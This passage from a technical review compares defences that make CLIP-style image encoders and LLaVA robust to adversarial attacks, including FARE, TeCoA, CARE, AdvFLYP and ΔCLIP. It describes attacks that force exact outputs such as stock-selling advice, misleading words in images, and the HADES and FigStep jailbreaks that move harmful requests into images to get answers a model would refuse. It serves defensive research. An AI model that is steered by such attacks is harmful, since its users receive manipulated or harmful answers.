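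Across 13 datasets other than ImageNet, Schlarmann and colleagues found that FARE preserved more clean accuracy than TeCoA on average, with almost the same accuracy under attack. Average clean accuracy fell from 73.1% to 54.2% with TeCoA and to 61.1% with FARE, while accuracy under attack was 31.9% and 32.4%, respectively. The loss of clean accuracy varied widely between datasets. On car models, clean accuracy fell from 77.9% to 37.9% with TeCoA but only to 63.8% with FARE. FARE did worse on satellite images, where clean accuracy fell from 62.6% to 18.3%, compared with 22.5% for TeCoA.

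Wang and colleagues suspect that both methods overfit to ImageNet, whose images are much less varied than CLIP's original data. Schlarmann and colleagues' results for TeCoA trained at the smaller budget of 2/255 fit this explanation. This model scored 80.2% on clean ImageNet images, five points above the original CLIP, but averaged 13 points below it on the other datasets. The smaller budget also gives less protection. FARE trained at 2/255 has 67.0% clean accuracy on those datasets, but only 20.5% accuracy under attacks at 4/255.

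The TextVQA result is the most relevant to written words, because its questions require reading text in a picture. TeCoA loses 47% of the original score and FARE loses 29%. On VQAv2, which asks general questions about images, they lose only 14% and 7%, so fine-tuning harms reading much more than general visual question answering. Schlarmann and colleagues found nearly the same drop in TextVQA scores on the clean images, from 37.1 to 20.7 for TeCoA and 27.6 for FARE.

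FARE preserves more reading ability than TeCoA, as its formula suggests, but it still loses more than a quarter, so the real encoder is far from an ideal copy. One plausible reason is that much of the text in these photographs is small, and an encoder trained to ignore slight pixel changes may also lose fine detail. The loss of reading ability is weak evidence of typographic robustness, because a model that can't read a distant shop sign may still be misled by a word in large letters. The next section covers a 2026 audit that tested such models directly on misleading text.

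### Attacks that dictate LLaVA's answer

A pixel attacker can also try to make LLaVA output an exact sentence, such as advice to sell stocks. Schlarmann and colleagues tested six target sentences on 25 images each, with 10,000 attack steps per image. With perturbations of up to 4/255, the attack succeeded every time against the original CLIP encoder and never against TeCoA or FARE encoders trained against perturbations of that size.

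The protection weakens as the budget grows. When Wang and colleagues raised it to 16/255, four times the training budget, the attack succeeded in 26.7% of cases with TeCoA and 65.0% with FARE, on ten images per sentence. TeCoA's lower rate may not be an advantage. Wang and colleagues suggest that LLaVA with TeCoA responds less to the image in general, which makes it harder to control but also less useful. During the attacks at 4/255, its captions scored 65 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with captions written by people, compared with 80 for FARE, so a failed attack can still leave the user with a wrong description.

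### New fine-tuning methods in 2026

Several methods published in 2026 aim to reduce the drop in accuracy on clean images. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (Nguyen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines TeCoA and FARE in a method called CARE. CARE trains two encoders side by side, one with each loss, and adds a term to both losses that keeps the encoders' outputs on clean images similar. The final encoder's weights are a running average of the two encoders' weights.

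*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvFLYP, which replaces ImageNet with one million image-caption pairs from the web and uses CLIP's original contrastive loss. The attack perturbs a whole batch of images to make them match the wrong captions, and the encoder learns to match them to the right ones. The full version adds loss terms that keep the encoder's outputs under attack close to its own clean outputs and to those of the original CLIP.

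*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAFT, which replaces the single text template with several descriptions of each class written by a language model. Zhang and colleagues had found that perturbations computed against "a photo of a dog" often fail to lower the image's similarity to richer descriptions, and so are poor training material.

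*Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds broader categories above the original classes, such as "equine" above "horse" and "zebra". The attack and the training then work on several levels of this hierarchy at once. The method can also use several alternative hierarchies for the same classes.

The table gives average accuracy in per cent over each paper's datasets. The datasets and attacks differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Each row uses the same budget for training and testing.

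| New method | Encoder and budget | Clean: CLIP | Clean: TeCoA | Clean: FARE | Clean: new | Attacked: TeCoA | Attacked: FARE | Attacked: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvFLYP, full version | ViT-B/32, 1/255 | 62.0 | 51.4 | 59.5 | 55.8 | 32.2 | 21.0 | 37.7 |
| SAFT | ViT-B/32, 1/255 | – | 43.1 | 58.7 | 55.3 | 26.0 | 17.9 | 35.4 |
| Hierarchical, five trees | ViT-B/32, 1/255 | 64.9 | 52.6 | 59.7 | 62.5 | 38.9 | 37.9 | 45.4 |
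| Hierarchical, one tree | ViT-B/32, 4/255 | 64.9 | 37.7 | 38.0 | 38.8 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 19.0 |
| CARE | ViT-L/14, 4/255 | 73.1 | 54.2 | 61.1 | 62.2 | 31.9 | 32.4 | 34.5 |

At 1/255, the hierarchical method with five trees loses only 2.4 points of clean accuracy, compared with 12.3 for TeCoA, and is also more accurate under attack. At 4/255, the same approach loses 26 points and improves on FARE by less than one. Most of the progress on clean accuracy is therefore limited to attacks that change each pixel value by at most one brightness step.

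CARE has the best of these results at the larger budget. Its ImageNet accuracy is 78.1% on clean images and 47.1% under attack, both higher than TeCoA's and FARE's in Schlarmann and colleagues' tests. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the TeCoA and FARE figures match those Schlarmann and colleagues published, and CARE's training used a learning rate five times higher than theirs. CARE scores 23.7 on TextVQA, between TeCoA's 20.7 and FARE's 27.6, so its gain in object recognition did not restore the lost reading ability.

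AdvFLYP's clean accuracy is also below FARE's, although AdvFLYP is far more robust. Web data did not solve the problem with ImageNet-A either, where Xing and colleagues measured a fall from 29.7% to 13.3%.

The SAFT result also needs caution because SAFT builds on TGA-ZSR, an earlier method whose robustness is disputed. Xing and colleagues trained TGA-ZSR on ImageNet and measured 37.9% accuracy under PGD but only 0.07% under AutoAttack. A drop this large usually means that misleading gradients made PGD ineffective and the model is still easy to fool. Zhang and colleagues trained TGA-ZSR on a smaller dataset and measured 28.9% under AutoAttack, compared with 30.1% for SAFT. The different training data may explain the disagreement. SAFT's lead over TGA-ZSR also shrinks from nearly four points under PGD to about one under AutoAttack.

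### Defending without changing the encoder

Test-time counterattacks alter the incoming image instead of CLIP's weights. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (Kim and Um, 2026) presents one called MAC. It makes a slightly altered copy of the image, for example with some blur or a small rotation. For both versions, it searches for a perturbation that moves CLIP's vector as far as possible from its current position, on the assumption that an attacked image's vector starts in the wrong place. It applies this perturbation strongly if the vector is unstable under further alterations, which is typical of attacked images, and weakly otherwise. CLIP's prediction is the average over the two versions.

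MAC barely reduces accuracy on clean images. Across ten datasets, ViT-B/32 scores 58.7% with MAC and 58.9% without it. Under a PGD attack at 4/255 optimised against CLIP alone, accuracy is 45.2% with MAC and zero without it. When Kim and Um let the attacker optimise against MAC as well, accuracy fell to 17.5%, which is the figure to use for MAC's pixel robustness.

### Whether the new methods address misleading text

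None of these five papers lists RTA-100, SCAM or any other set of images with misleading words among its test datasets. They test on photographs, sketches, textures and satellite images, and some also test captioning or question answering. Dong and colleagues report "text-level attacks", but these change the sentences given to the text encoder, not the image.

Several of the methods limit the drop in accuracy on clean images by holding the new encoder close to the original one. CARE includes FARE's loss, and MAC keeps the original encoder itself. In AdvFLYP, the terms that compare image vectors raised clean accuracy from 54.3% to 57.5% when Xing and colleagues added them alone. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar constraint, which limits how far each image's vector may drift from the original. This is again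 an inference from the formulas, but to the extent that such methods reproduce CLIP's behaviour on clean images, they also reproduce its response to a photograph that has a misleading note and no pixel perturbation.

AdvFLYP may strengthen that response, because its contrastive loss on web captions rewards the model for reading text in images, as CLIP's original training did. SAFT and the hierarchical method use ImageNet-style labels. Like TeCoA, they can penalise the model for following a word only when a training image contains a word that conflicts with its label. The hierarchical method's broader categories miss some of these conflicts. If a horse has a "zebra" sign on it, an encoder that follows the sign is still correct at the level of "equine".

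## Pixel-robust CLIP models tested on misleading text: a 2026 audit

Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, tested FARE and TeCoA encoders on images with misleading words. The encoders scored poorly, and the team concluded that adversarial fine-tuning can worsen the typographic weakness. The scores are no evidence that pixel robustness carries over to written words. But they don't show that fine-tuning makes an encoder more likely to follow text, because the same kind of encoder also recognises fewer objects when there is no misleading text.

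### The models and the test images

The audit covers 22 models. Six are pixel-robust versions of CLIP. Four of these were trained with FARE, which keeps the encoder's vectors close to the original CLIP's, and two with TeCoA, which matches attacked images to ImageNet's class names. For comparison, Jia and colleagues included three of OpenAI's CLIP encoders, a CLIP model built on ResNet (an older type of image network) and four SigLIP2 encoders. The other eight, four versions of PaLiGemma 2 (which uses a SigLIP encoder) and four of BLIP-2, pair an image encoder with a language model.

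The team used four sets of images for classification besides ordinary ImageNet photographs. Two of them contain misleading words. RTA-100 shows wrongly tagged objects, and ImageNet-typo consists of ImageNet photographs that a program overlaid with wrong class names.

The other two sets have no added words. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 difficult photographs, which people recognise about 90% of the time. LangAdv contains generated images of ten kinds of animal in odd scenes, such as green dogs stretching in fog. A genetic algorithm refined the prompts over eight generations to find those whose images most often fooled a classifier.

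Jia and colleagues also tested visual question answering and segmentation, in which a model marks the pixels that belong to a named object. For both tasks, they overlaid misleading words on the images of a standard dataset.

### Low scores for robust CLIP, high scores for SigLIP2

Robust CLIP named the object correctly in 31.6% of the RTA-100 photographs and 34.17% of the ImageNet-A photographs. Standard CLIP did particularly badly on LangAdv, at 38.25%. Jia and colleagues show the other scores only in charts. They write that robust CLIP scored below standard CLIP in most cases and that SigLIP2 scored highest in nearly all of them.

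Other papers give very different RTA-100 scores for standard CLIP. Azuma and Matsui measured 47.2%, while *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) lists 66% for a CLIP encoder without a defence. This 19-point gap is larger than the 16-point gap between Azuma and Matsui's figure and robust CLIP's 31.6%. The choice of encoder, the wording of the captions and the list of possible answers can all change the score. Robust CLIP is clearly weak on RTA-100, but figures from different papers can't show how much of that weakness fine-tuning caused.

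SigLIP2 leads even though it was not trained against pixel attacks. Part of its lead may come from SigLIP's design. When Westerhoff and colleagues compared encoders trained on the same image collection, the SigLIP models averaged 75.8% on handwritten attack words and the CLIP models averaged 69.0%.

The audit's text gives no separate figures for robust CLIP on the other two tasks, segmentation and question answering. Both the added words and the LangAdv images substantially reduced segmentation quality. The words had little effect on BLIP-2, but it was poor at segmentation in general. Attacks also lowered question-answering accuracy, though SigLIP2 remained comparatively stable.

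The question-answering test does not isolate the image encoders. Jia and colleagues tested SigLIP2 through PaLiGemma 2, which has a modern language model, and CLIP through an older system that processes the question with a small recurrent network. A better language component could account for some of SigLIP2's advantage. LLaVA's resistance to misleading words also varied widely between language models that shared one image encoder.

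### Attention maps and single-head masking

Each layer of a Vision Transformer contains several attention heads, which pass information between patches of the image. To estimate which patches influenced an answer, Jia and colleagues combined each head's attention weights $A_h$ with the gradient of the score $y_t$ for a class $t$:

$$\bar A=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial A_h}\odot A_h\right),$$

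where $H$ is the number of heads and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. A connection between two patches counts only if strengthening it would raise the score for class $t$. Combining the results across layers gives a heat map of the image.

On images with misleading words, standard CLIP's heat maps concentrated on the text. Robust CLIP's maps were smoother and less concentrated, though the words still affected them. SigLIP2 and BLIP-2 focused less on text when the object was clear but used it when the object was ambiguous.

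These maps do not support the claim of amplification. If fine-tuning had strengthened the response to text, robust CLIP's maps should focus more on the letters than standard CLIP's do, but the team describes less concentrated attention. The maps also depend on $t$. A map for the class named by the word in the image will tend to highlight the letters in any model that can read, and the paper does not specify which class it used for its examples.

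Masking tests the heads more directly. A layer adds the outputs of its heads to its own input,

$$x_{l+1}=x_l+\sum_{h=1}^{H}O_l^h a_l^h,$$

where $a_l^h$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $l$ and $O_l^h$ is a matrix of learned weights. Masking a head deletes its term from the sum. Jia and colleagues masked one head of standard CLIP at a time and marked as critical those that changed accuracy by more than 15%. They found that certain heads responded disproportionately to text in the images with misleading words. They saw no consistent pattern on ImageNet-A or LangAdv, and no such dominant heads in SigLIP2 or BLIP-2.

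The chart's caption does not specify whether accuracy rose or fell when the team masked a critical head. A rise would suggest that the head had been passing on the misleading word, while a fall would suggest that it had been helping to recognise the object. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) found heads of the first kind in the second half of CLIP's layers. These heads carry information about written words, and switching off a group of them raised accuracy on images with misleading words by up to 22%.

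The masking results cover standard CLIP, so they do not show whether these heads work the same way after adversarial fine-tuning. The heads probably still carry information about text, because FARE and TeCoA start from CLIP's weights and fine-tune them for only two epochs. Masking the same heads in an original encoder and its FARE version would test this.

Jia and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, which splits an encoder's output into features, each active for only a few images. Rarely used, specialised features became more prominent on RTA-100, ImageNet-A and LangAdv. The last two sets have no misleading labels, so the change is not specific to text.

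### Unmatched encoders and weaker object recognition

The claim that fine-tuning amplifies the weakness requires comparing each fine-tuned encoder with the model it started from. The audit reports one figure, apparently an average, for all six robust encoders and does not list their sizes, input resolutions or pixel budgets. It also pools FARE with TeCoA, although their losses treat text differently.

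Results from Wang and colleagues show how much these details matter. All the encoders in the table are ViT-L/14, and the figures are percentage accuracy on unattacked images. ObjectNet contains photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and places.

| Encoder | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 75.5 | 70.8 | 68.9 |
| Original CLIP, larger input images | 76.6 | 77.5 | 71.7 |
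| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 74.5 | 40.6 | 53.4 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 80.1 | 32.5 | 47.6 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 70.8 | 23.7 | 43.9 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 74.9 | 19.8 | 39.6 |

On ImageNet-A, the best fine-tuned encoder scores about twice as high as the worst. The original CLIP models vary even more. The version with larger input images reaches 77.5%, while the smaller ViT-B/32 scored 29.7% in tests by Xing and colleagues. Robust CLIP's 34.17% in the audit is between these two scores and less than half of the higher one.

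Robust CLIP's low score on RTA-100 may partly reflect damage to object recognition, not only the effect of the words. Jia and colleagues note that its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs is comparable to standard CLIP's, but both methods train on ImageNet, so such damage shows up least there. The four fine-tuned encoders in the table average 75.1% on ImageNet, almost the same as the original, but only 46.1% on ObjectNet, a third below the original's 68.9%.

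That loss is large enough to explain the audit's result without any change in how the encoders respond to text. Reducing Azuma and Matsui's 47.2% on RTA-100 by the same proportion gives 31.6%, which is robust CLIP's score. The exact match is a coincidence, because the 47.2% comes from a smaller encoder, the audit's six robust encoders must include at least two that are not in the table, and RTA-100's objects differ from ObjectNet's. A proper control would run the same encoders on the RTA-100 photographs with the words painted over.

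### How worse object recognition lowers accuracy under attack

Suppose four models each classify 1,000 photographs with misleading tags, choosing from 100 possible answers:

| Model | Names the object | Gives the written word | Gives another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard encoder | 480 | 400 | 120 |
| Fine-tuned A | 320 | 400 | 280 |
| Fine-tuned B | 320 | 200 | 480 |
| Fine-tuned C | 320 | 600 | 80 |

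Of 1,000 photographs, the standard encoder gives the written word for 400 and correctly names the object in 80% of the other 600, so its accuracy is 48%. Model A also gives the written word for 400, but correctly names the object in only 53% of the other 600. Its accuracy is lower, at 32%, only because it recognises objects less well.

Models B and C have the same accuracy as A for different reasons. B follows the misleading word half as often as the standard encoder, but it recognises objects so poorly that its accuracy is still lower. C recognises objects as well as the standard encoder when it ignores the word, but it follows the word in 60% of cases. Of the three, only C fits the description of an amplified typographic weakness.

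The text confusion rate distinguishes the three models, at 40% for A, 20% for B and 60% for C. For classification, Jia and colleagues report only accuracy, so the audit's 31.6% could have come from a model like any of the three.

### Harmful words in images: a result in the opposite direction

Two other papers found that pixel-robust encoders made multimodal language models harder to attack with words in images. Both used HADES, a jailbreak attack that tries to get a harmful answer the model would normally refuse to give. HADES moves the harmful words from the written request into the image as readable text and adds a generated picture on the same theme.

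*Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) tested LLaVA on 600 harmful instructions with each of five image encoders. Two of the encoders, ViT-H and ViT-G, are large Vision Transformers that had been adversarially trained on web-scale data and then on ImageNet. Sim-CLIP, like FARE, is a fine-tuning method. It trains the encoder to give an image and its attacked version vectors that point in similar directions. The table shows the attack's success rate (lower is better) and LLaVA's score on TextVQA, a reading test, both as percentages.

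| Encoder in LLaVA | HADES success | TextVQA, clean |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.4 | 44.1 |
| FARE | 55.9 | 33.4 |
| Sim-CLIP | 55.8 | 24.9 |
| Robust ViT-G | 48.1 | 24.3 |
| Robust ViT-H | 45.4 | 25.1 |

Every pixel-robust encoder lowered the attack's success rate but also made LLaVA worse at reading. HADES works only if the model reads the words in the image, so an encoder that loses visual information in general could do better on HADES and worse on RTA-100, where the model has to ignore the word and name the object. The HADES results do not contradict the audit, and they are weak evidence of typographic robustness.

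Poor reading does not explain all of the differences. LLaVA reads much worse with Sim-CLIP than with FARE, yet the attack succeeds equally often against both. It reads about as badly with Sim-CLIP as with the two large encoders, but the attack's success rate is 8 to 10 points lower with the large ones. Malik and colleagues also trained LLaVA's language model together with the large encoders, whereas FARE and Sim-CLIP are designed to replace CLIP without retraining. This training may have changed how readily the model complies with harmful requests.

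Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks*, found larger drops. For requests about violence, FARE reduced the attack's success rate from 96.0% to 77.0% on a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA and from 84.0% to 74.5% on a 13-billion-parameter one. However, they used the full version of HADES, which also adds a pixel perturbation, so part of the improvement may come from FARE's pixel robustness rather than robustness to the words. They also counted irrelevant answers as failed attacks, which favours an encoder that gives the language model a poor description of the image.

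### Four explanations and how to separate them

Researchers could separate the possible causes of the low RTA-100 score with pairs of photographs that differ only in the word. Let $x$ be a photograph with a blank note, $x'$ the same photograph with the misleading word on the note, and $m$ the encoder's score for the object minus its score for the word. The effect of the word is

$$D=m(x)-m(x').$$

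In a choice between the object and the word, the encoder is correct when $m(x)>D$. Weaker object recognition lowers $m(x)$, and a stronger response to text raises $D$.

This measurement is more informative than the text confusion rate, which can rise even when the effect of the word has not changed. Suppose an encoder has $m(x)=3$ and $D=2$, so the object still leads by 1 after someone writes the word. If fine-tuning reduces $m(x)$ to 1 and leaves $D$ at 2, the word now leads by 1.

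The SCAM photographs already exist in the two versions this test needs. Running the test on an original ViT-L/14 and its FARE and TeCoA fine-tuned versions would keep model size and resolution the same. Fine-tuning can shrink or stretch all of an encoder's scores, so a fair comparison would first divide each encoder's $m$ and $D$ by how much its scores normally vary between captions.

Misleading text lies far outside the pixel budgets used in training, which explains why pixel robustness brings no benefit on RTA-100. It does not explain why the robust models score below the original encoder, because a lack of protection alone would leave $m(x)$ and $D$ roughly as they were.

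The encoders, especially those trained with FARE, may also inherit CLIP's response to text. If so, $D$ should be closer to its original value in FARE than in TeCoA, and closer in encoders trained at 2/255, which generally stay nearer to CLIP's behaviour on clean images. The audit's pooled figure can't confirm or rule out either prediction.

Another possibility is that the fine-tuned encoder retains large, high-contrast letters better than the details of objects. Text would then have more influence relative to the object, even though the encoder was worse at reading overall. If so, small words should have much less effect on the fine-tuned encoder than on the original, and large words about the same effect. SCAM records the size of every sticky note, so its photographs could also be used to test this.

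Some indirect evidence supports this explanation. When Wang and colleagues attacked adversarially trained versions of LLaVA with perturbations of up to 16/255, the pixel changes seemed to form parts of the sentence the attack was trying to produce. This suggests that letter shapes remain an effective way to influence such a model. However, Wang and colleagues show only a few sample images, from models with a different encoder and training method.

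Of the four explanations, weaker object recognition has the most direct support, because Wang and colleagues measured large accuracy losses on photographs without misleading text. If it is correct, $m(x)$ should be smaller and $D$ should change little. When the list of possible answers is long, more answers should also match neither the object nor the word. All four explanations could be partly correct, but fine-tuning amplifies CLIP's response to text only if $D$ is larger in the fine-tuned encoder than in the original.

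## ΔCLIP and Δ²LLaVA: adversarial training from the start

FARE and TeCoA encoders recognise fewer objects than the CLIP model they start from, which makes it hard to tell how they respond to misleading words. Wang and colleagues suspected that this loss came from brief fine-tuning on ImageNet, not from adversarial training itself. They trained a CLIP-style encoder called ΔCLIP on perturbed web images from the start, then trained LLaVA on perturbed images too. The resulting models are much more accurate under pixel attacks, and most of them read nearly as well as an ordinary LLaVA. Wang and colleagues did not test them on misleading labels, but noticed that strong pixel attacks on the finished models began to look like writing.

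### Stage one: contrastive training on perturbed web images

ΔCLIP's main loss is CLIP's original one, computed on attacked images. Take a batch of $N$ image-caption pairs, and let $v_i$ be the encoder's vector for the perturbed image $x_i+\delta_i$ and $w_i$ the vector for its caption. The loss is

$$L_{\text{con}}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\cos(v_i,w_i)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(v_i,w_k)/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{\cos(v_i,w_i)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(v_k,w_i)/\tau}}\right].$$

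The first term compares each image with every caption in the batch, and the second compares each caption with every image. As with FARE and TeCoA, the attacker raises the loss and training lowers it by adjusting the image encoder's weights $\theta$:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{|\delta_{i,k}|\le\varepsilon}\;L_{\text{con}}.$$

The text encoder had been pretrained on unperturbed data and stayed frozen. Wang and colleagues also added a second loss that trains the model to write the caption from the image, because it improved both clean accuracy and robustness in early experiments. The images came from DataComp-1B, a web collection, and the captions were an equal mix of originals and captions written by an AI model.

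Training on this scale is affordable only because most of it uses small images and weak attacks:

| Stage | Image size | Samples | PGD steps | Budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 × 112 | 5.12 billion | 2 | 4/255 |
| 2 | 224 × 224 | 512 million | 3 | 4/255 |
| 3 | 336 × 336 | 128 million | 4 | 8/255 |

The encoder is a ViT-H/14, which cuts an image into 64 patches at the smallest size and 576 at the largest. If the computation per pass is proportional to the number of patches, this schedule needs about a ninth of the computation required to process every sample at the last stage's settings. Training still took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips and used more than 2,000 times as many images as FARE's two passes through ImageNet.

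The schedule may also affect what the encoder learns about text. Nearly 90% of the samples were 112 pixels wide. At that size, most signs and labels in a photograph are illegible, but large lettering is still readable.

### ΔCLIP's accuracy and the missing baseline

The table compares ΔCLIP with OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, with all figures in percentages. The attacks use a budget of 4/255, at which OpenAI's CLIP scores zero on every dataset in the table.

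| Dataset | OpenAI CLIP, clean | ΔCLIP, clean | ΔCLIP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.5 | 74.8 | 60.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 70.8 | 46.1 | 21.6 |
| ObjectNet | 68.9 | 63.3 | 42.9 |
| Car models | 77.9 | 91.7 | 88.0 |
| Satellite images | 62.6 | 37.8 | 5.0 |
| Average of nine datasets unrelated to ImageNet | 72.7 | 73.0 | 56.3 |

The nine datasets in the last row include the cars and satellite images. FARE averages 56.6% across all nine without an attack, so ΔCLIP is about as accurate under attack as FARE is without one. The exception is satellite images, on which ΔCLIP does worse under attack than either FARE or TeCoA.

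These results do not show that adversarial training has no drawbacks, because ΔCLIP differs from the FARE and TeCoA encoders in several ways besides its training method. ΔCLIP uses a ViT-H/14, which has about 632 million parameters, while the other two use a ViT-L/14, which has about 304 million. ΔCLIP also takes larger images and was trained on different web data. Its last training stage used perturbations of up to 8/255, twice the limit used for the two baselines.

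Training data alone can change some of these scores substantially. An ordinary CLIP trained on LAION-400M scores 89.6% on car models, so ΔCLIP's lead over OpenAI's CLIP there probably has little to do with robustness. On ImageNet-A, the same LAION model scores almost exactly the same as ΔCLIP, so ΔCLIP's 25-point deficit against OpenAI's CLIP may not come from adversarial training either. Measuring how much accuracy is lost to adversarial training would require comparing ΔCLIP with an ordinary ViT-H/14 trained on the same images and captions. Wang and colleagues report no such model. It would probably beat OpenAI's ViT-L/14, since it would be larger and trained on more data, so adversarial training probably lowers accuracy by more than the table suggests.

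### Stage two: instruction tuning on perturbed images

LLaVA learns to answer questions about images in a step called instruction tuning. For an image $x$ and a text consisting of an instruction and its answer, the loss is

$$L_{\text{inst}}(x,y)=-\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{answer}}\log p_\phi\big(y_t \mid f_\theta(x),\,y_{<t}\big),$$

where $y_t$ is the next piece of text and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Training on clean images with ΔCLIP as the encoder gives ΔLLaVA. For Δ²LLaVA, an attacker first perturbs each image to make the correct next piece less likely, and the model learns to predict it anyway:

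$$\min_\phi\;\max_{|\delta_k|\le\varepsilon}\;L_{\text{inst}}(x+\delta,\,y).$$

Wang and colleagues trained one version with three attack steps at 4/255 and another with five steps at 8/255. They also trained the image encoder at a twentieth of the normal learning rate, whereas standard LLaVA training keeps it frozen. The table gives accuracy on VQAv2 and the reading test TextVQA.

| Model | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 4/255 | VQAv2, 8/255 | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, 4/255 | TextVQA, 8/255 |
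|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, OpenAI CLIP | 71.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 37.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ΔLLaVA | 74.8 | 59.6 | 41.1 | 42.7 | 29.8 | 17.7 |
| Δ²LLaVA, trained at 4/255 | 73.8 | 64.9 | 43.9 | 43.3 | 31.1 | 19.4 |
| Δ²LLaVA, trained at 8/255 | 69.5 | 61.0 | 52.4 | 38.2 | 32.4 | 22.5 |

ΔLLaVA scores higher on reading than ordinary LLaVA in this table, but the ordinary model receives smaller images. In a separate test where both receive images of 336 by 336 pixels, ordinary LLaVA scores 46.1% on TextVQA and ΔLLaVA scores 45.1%. This one-point loss is much smaller than that of FARE, which scores 27.1% on the same test.

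Most of the robustness comes from the encoder. The second stage adds little against attacks at 4/255, and against larger attacks it helps mainly when training also used a larger budget. Training with the larger budget lowers clean accuracy, and the loss is greater for reading than for general question answering. Scores are 12% lower on TextVQA and 6% lower on VQAv2 than for the version trained at 4/255.

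The second stage matters more against an attacker who tries to dictate LLaVA's exact answer. At 16/255, this attack succeeds in 55.0% of cases against ΔLLaVA, 20.0% against the Δ²LLaVA trained at 4/255 and 3.3% against the one trained at 8/255. Each figure comes from only 60 attempts, so 3.3% means two successes. Failed attacks also make captions worse. The most robust version's captions score 108 on CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions, under attacks at 4/255 but only 37 at 16/255.

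### Perturbations that begin to look like writing

The letter shapes mentioned in the previous section appeared at 16/255, in images that Wang and colleagues had perturbed to make Δ²LLaVA output a sentence about selling stocks. The attack only follows the gradient towards pixels that make the sentence more likely, with no explicit instruction to produce letters.

A budget of 16/255 is large enough for faint writing. An attacker who brightens the letters by 16 steps and darkens their surroundings by 16 creates a contrast of 32 steps, about an eighth of the full range. At 4/255 the contrast is at most 8 steps, which is hard to see. A real label in black ink is still far outside the 16/255 budget, but if the typographic attacker may use faint text, some typographic attacks also fit within it.

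A plausible explanation is that adversarial training stops the model from responding to patterns people can't see, so the attacker has to use features the model needs for its normal tasks. If the model can read, writing a sentence in the image is one of the most direct ways to suggest that sentence to it. Wang and colleagues compare their observation to earlier work, co-authored by two of them, in which pixel attacks on adversarially trained classifiers changed the image in meaningful ways.

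If this explanation is right, pixel robustness and typographic robustness are connected at large pixel budgets, because a model that learned not to repeat or obey writing in an image would also block one of the remaining pixel attacks. Training against larger pixel budgets could also block this attack, but perhaps by making the model worse at reading faint text. The version trained at 8/255 has a lower TextVQA score, which fits that possibility.

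However, the only evidence is a few sample images that the researchers judged by eye, without counting how often letters appear. The samples also do not show that the letters make the attack work. With this sentence at 16/255, the attack succeeded on three of ten images against the Δ²LLaVA trained at 4/255 and on none of ten against the one trained at 8/255. Some of the images with apparent writing may therefore come from failed attacks.

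Stronger tests would be easy to run. Researchers could use a text-recognition program to check whether the marks are legible, and erase or scramble the letter shapes to see whether the attack still works. They could also try the attack on other models that can read, since legible writing should affect those models and ordinary perturbations often do not.

Even if confirmed, the result would concern a slightly different problem from a mislabelled object. The attack tries to make LLaVA output a whole sentence, so letters are a natural solution. An attack that tries to make a classifier label a dog as a car might produce wheels instead. Wang and colleagues suggest that training LLaVA on images containing typographic attacks might make it more robust, but leave this to future work. For this they cite FigStep, an attack that puts harmful instructions into an image rather than wrong names for objects.

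### Which robust encoders work well in LLaVA

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested a wider range of encoders, including one the size of OpenAI's ViT-L/14. They began with a low-compute test meant to predict which encoders would work in LLaVA. They fitted a single matrix to map a robust encoder's output to CLIP's image vectors, then measured zero-shot accuracy under a PGD attack at 1/255. Encoders trained adversarially on web-scale image-text data did much better than those trained only on ImageNet.

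They then trained LLaVA with several of these encoders. In the table, captioning scores are CIDEr and TextVQA scores are percentages. The attack is a strong version of APGD at 8/255.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Adversarial training | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | None | 121.3 | 1.6 | 42.9 | 0.0 |
| FARE ViT-L/14 | Fine-tuning on ImageNet | 108.7 | 17.9 | 31.0 | 5.7 |
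| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet only | 77.3 | 11.3 | 9.8 | 1.2 |
| AdvXL-H | Web data, then ImageNet | 106.3 | 43.9 | 21.0 | 8.1 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | Web data only | 120.3 | 53.1 | 39.0 | 16.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | Web data only | 122.7 | 57.2 | 42.3 | 17.8 |

AdvXLCLIP-L allows a fairer comparison than ΔCLIP because it has the same size and image resolution as OpenAI's CLIP and FARE. Its reading score is 9% lower than that of OpenAI's CLIP, while FARE's is 28% lower, and its captions are almost as good as those of OpenAI's CLIP. Adversarial training on web data from the start therefore reduces the loss in clean performance even without a larger encoder. The training data still differ from OpenAI's, so the exact effect of adversarial training on clean performance remains uncertain.

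AdvXL-H, the robust ViT-H from the HADES test in the previous section, went through the extra ImageNet stage. It scores only half as much on TextVQA as AdvXLCLIP-H, the ViT-H encoder without that stage, and is also less robust. This supports Wang and colleagues' suspicion about ImageNet, whose labels do little to make an encoder keep information about printed words.

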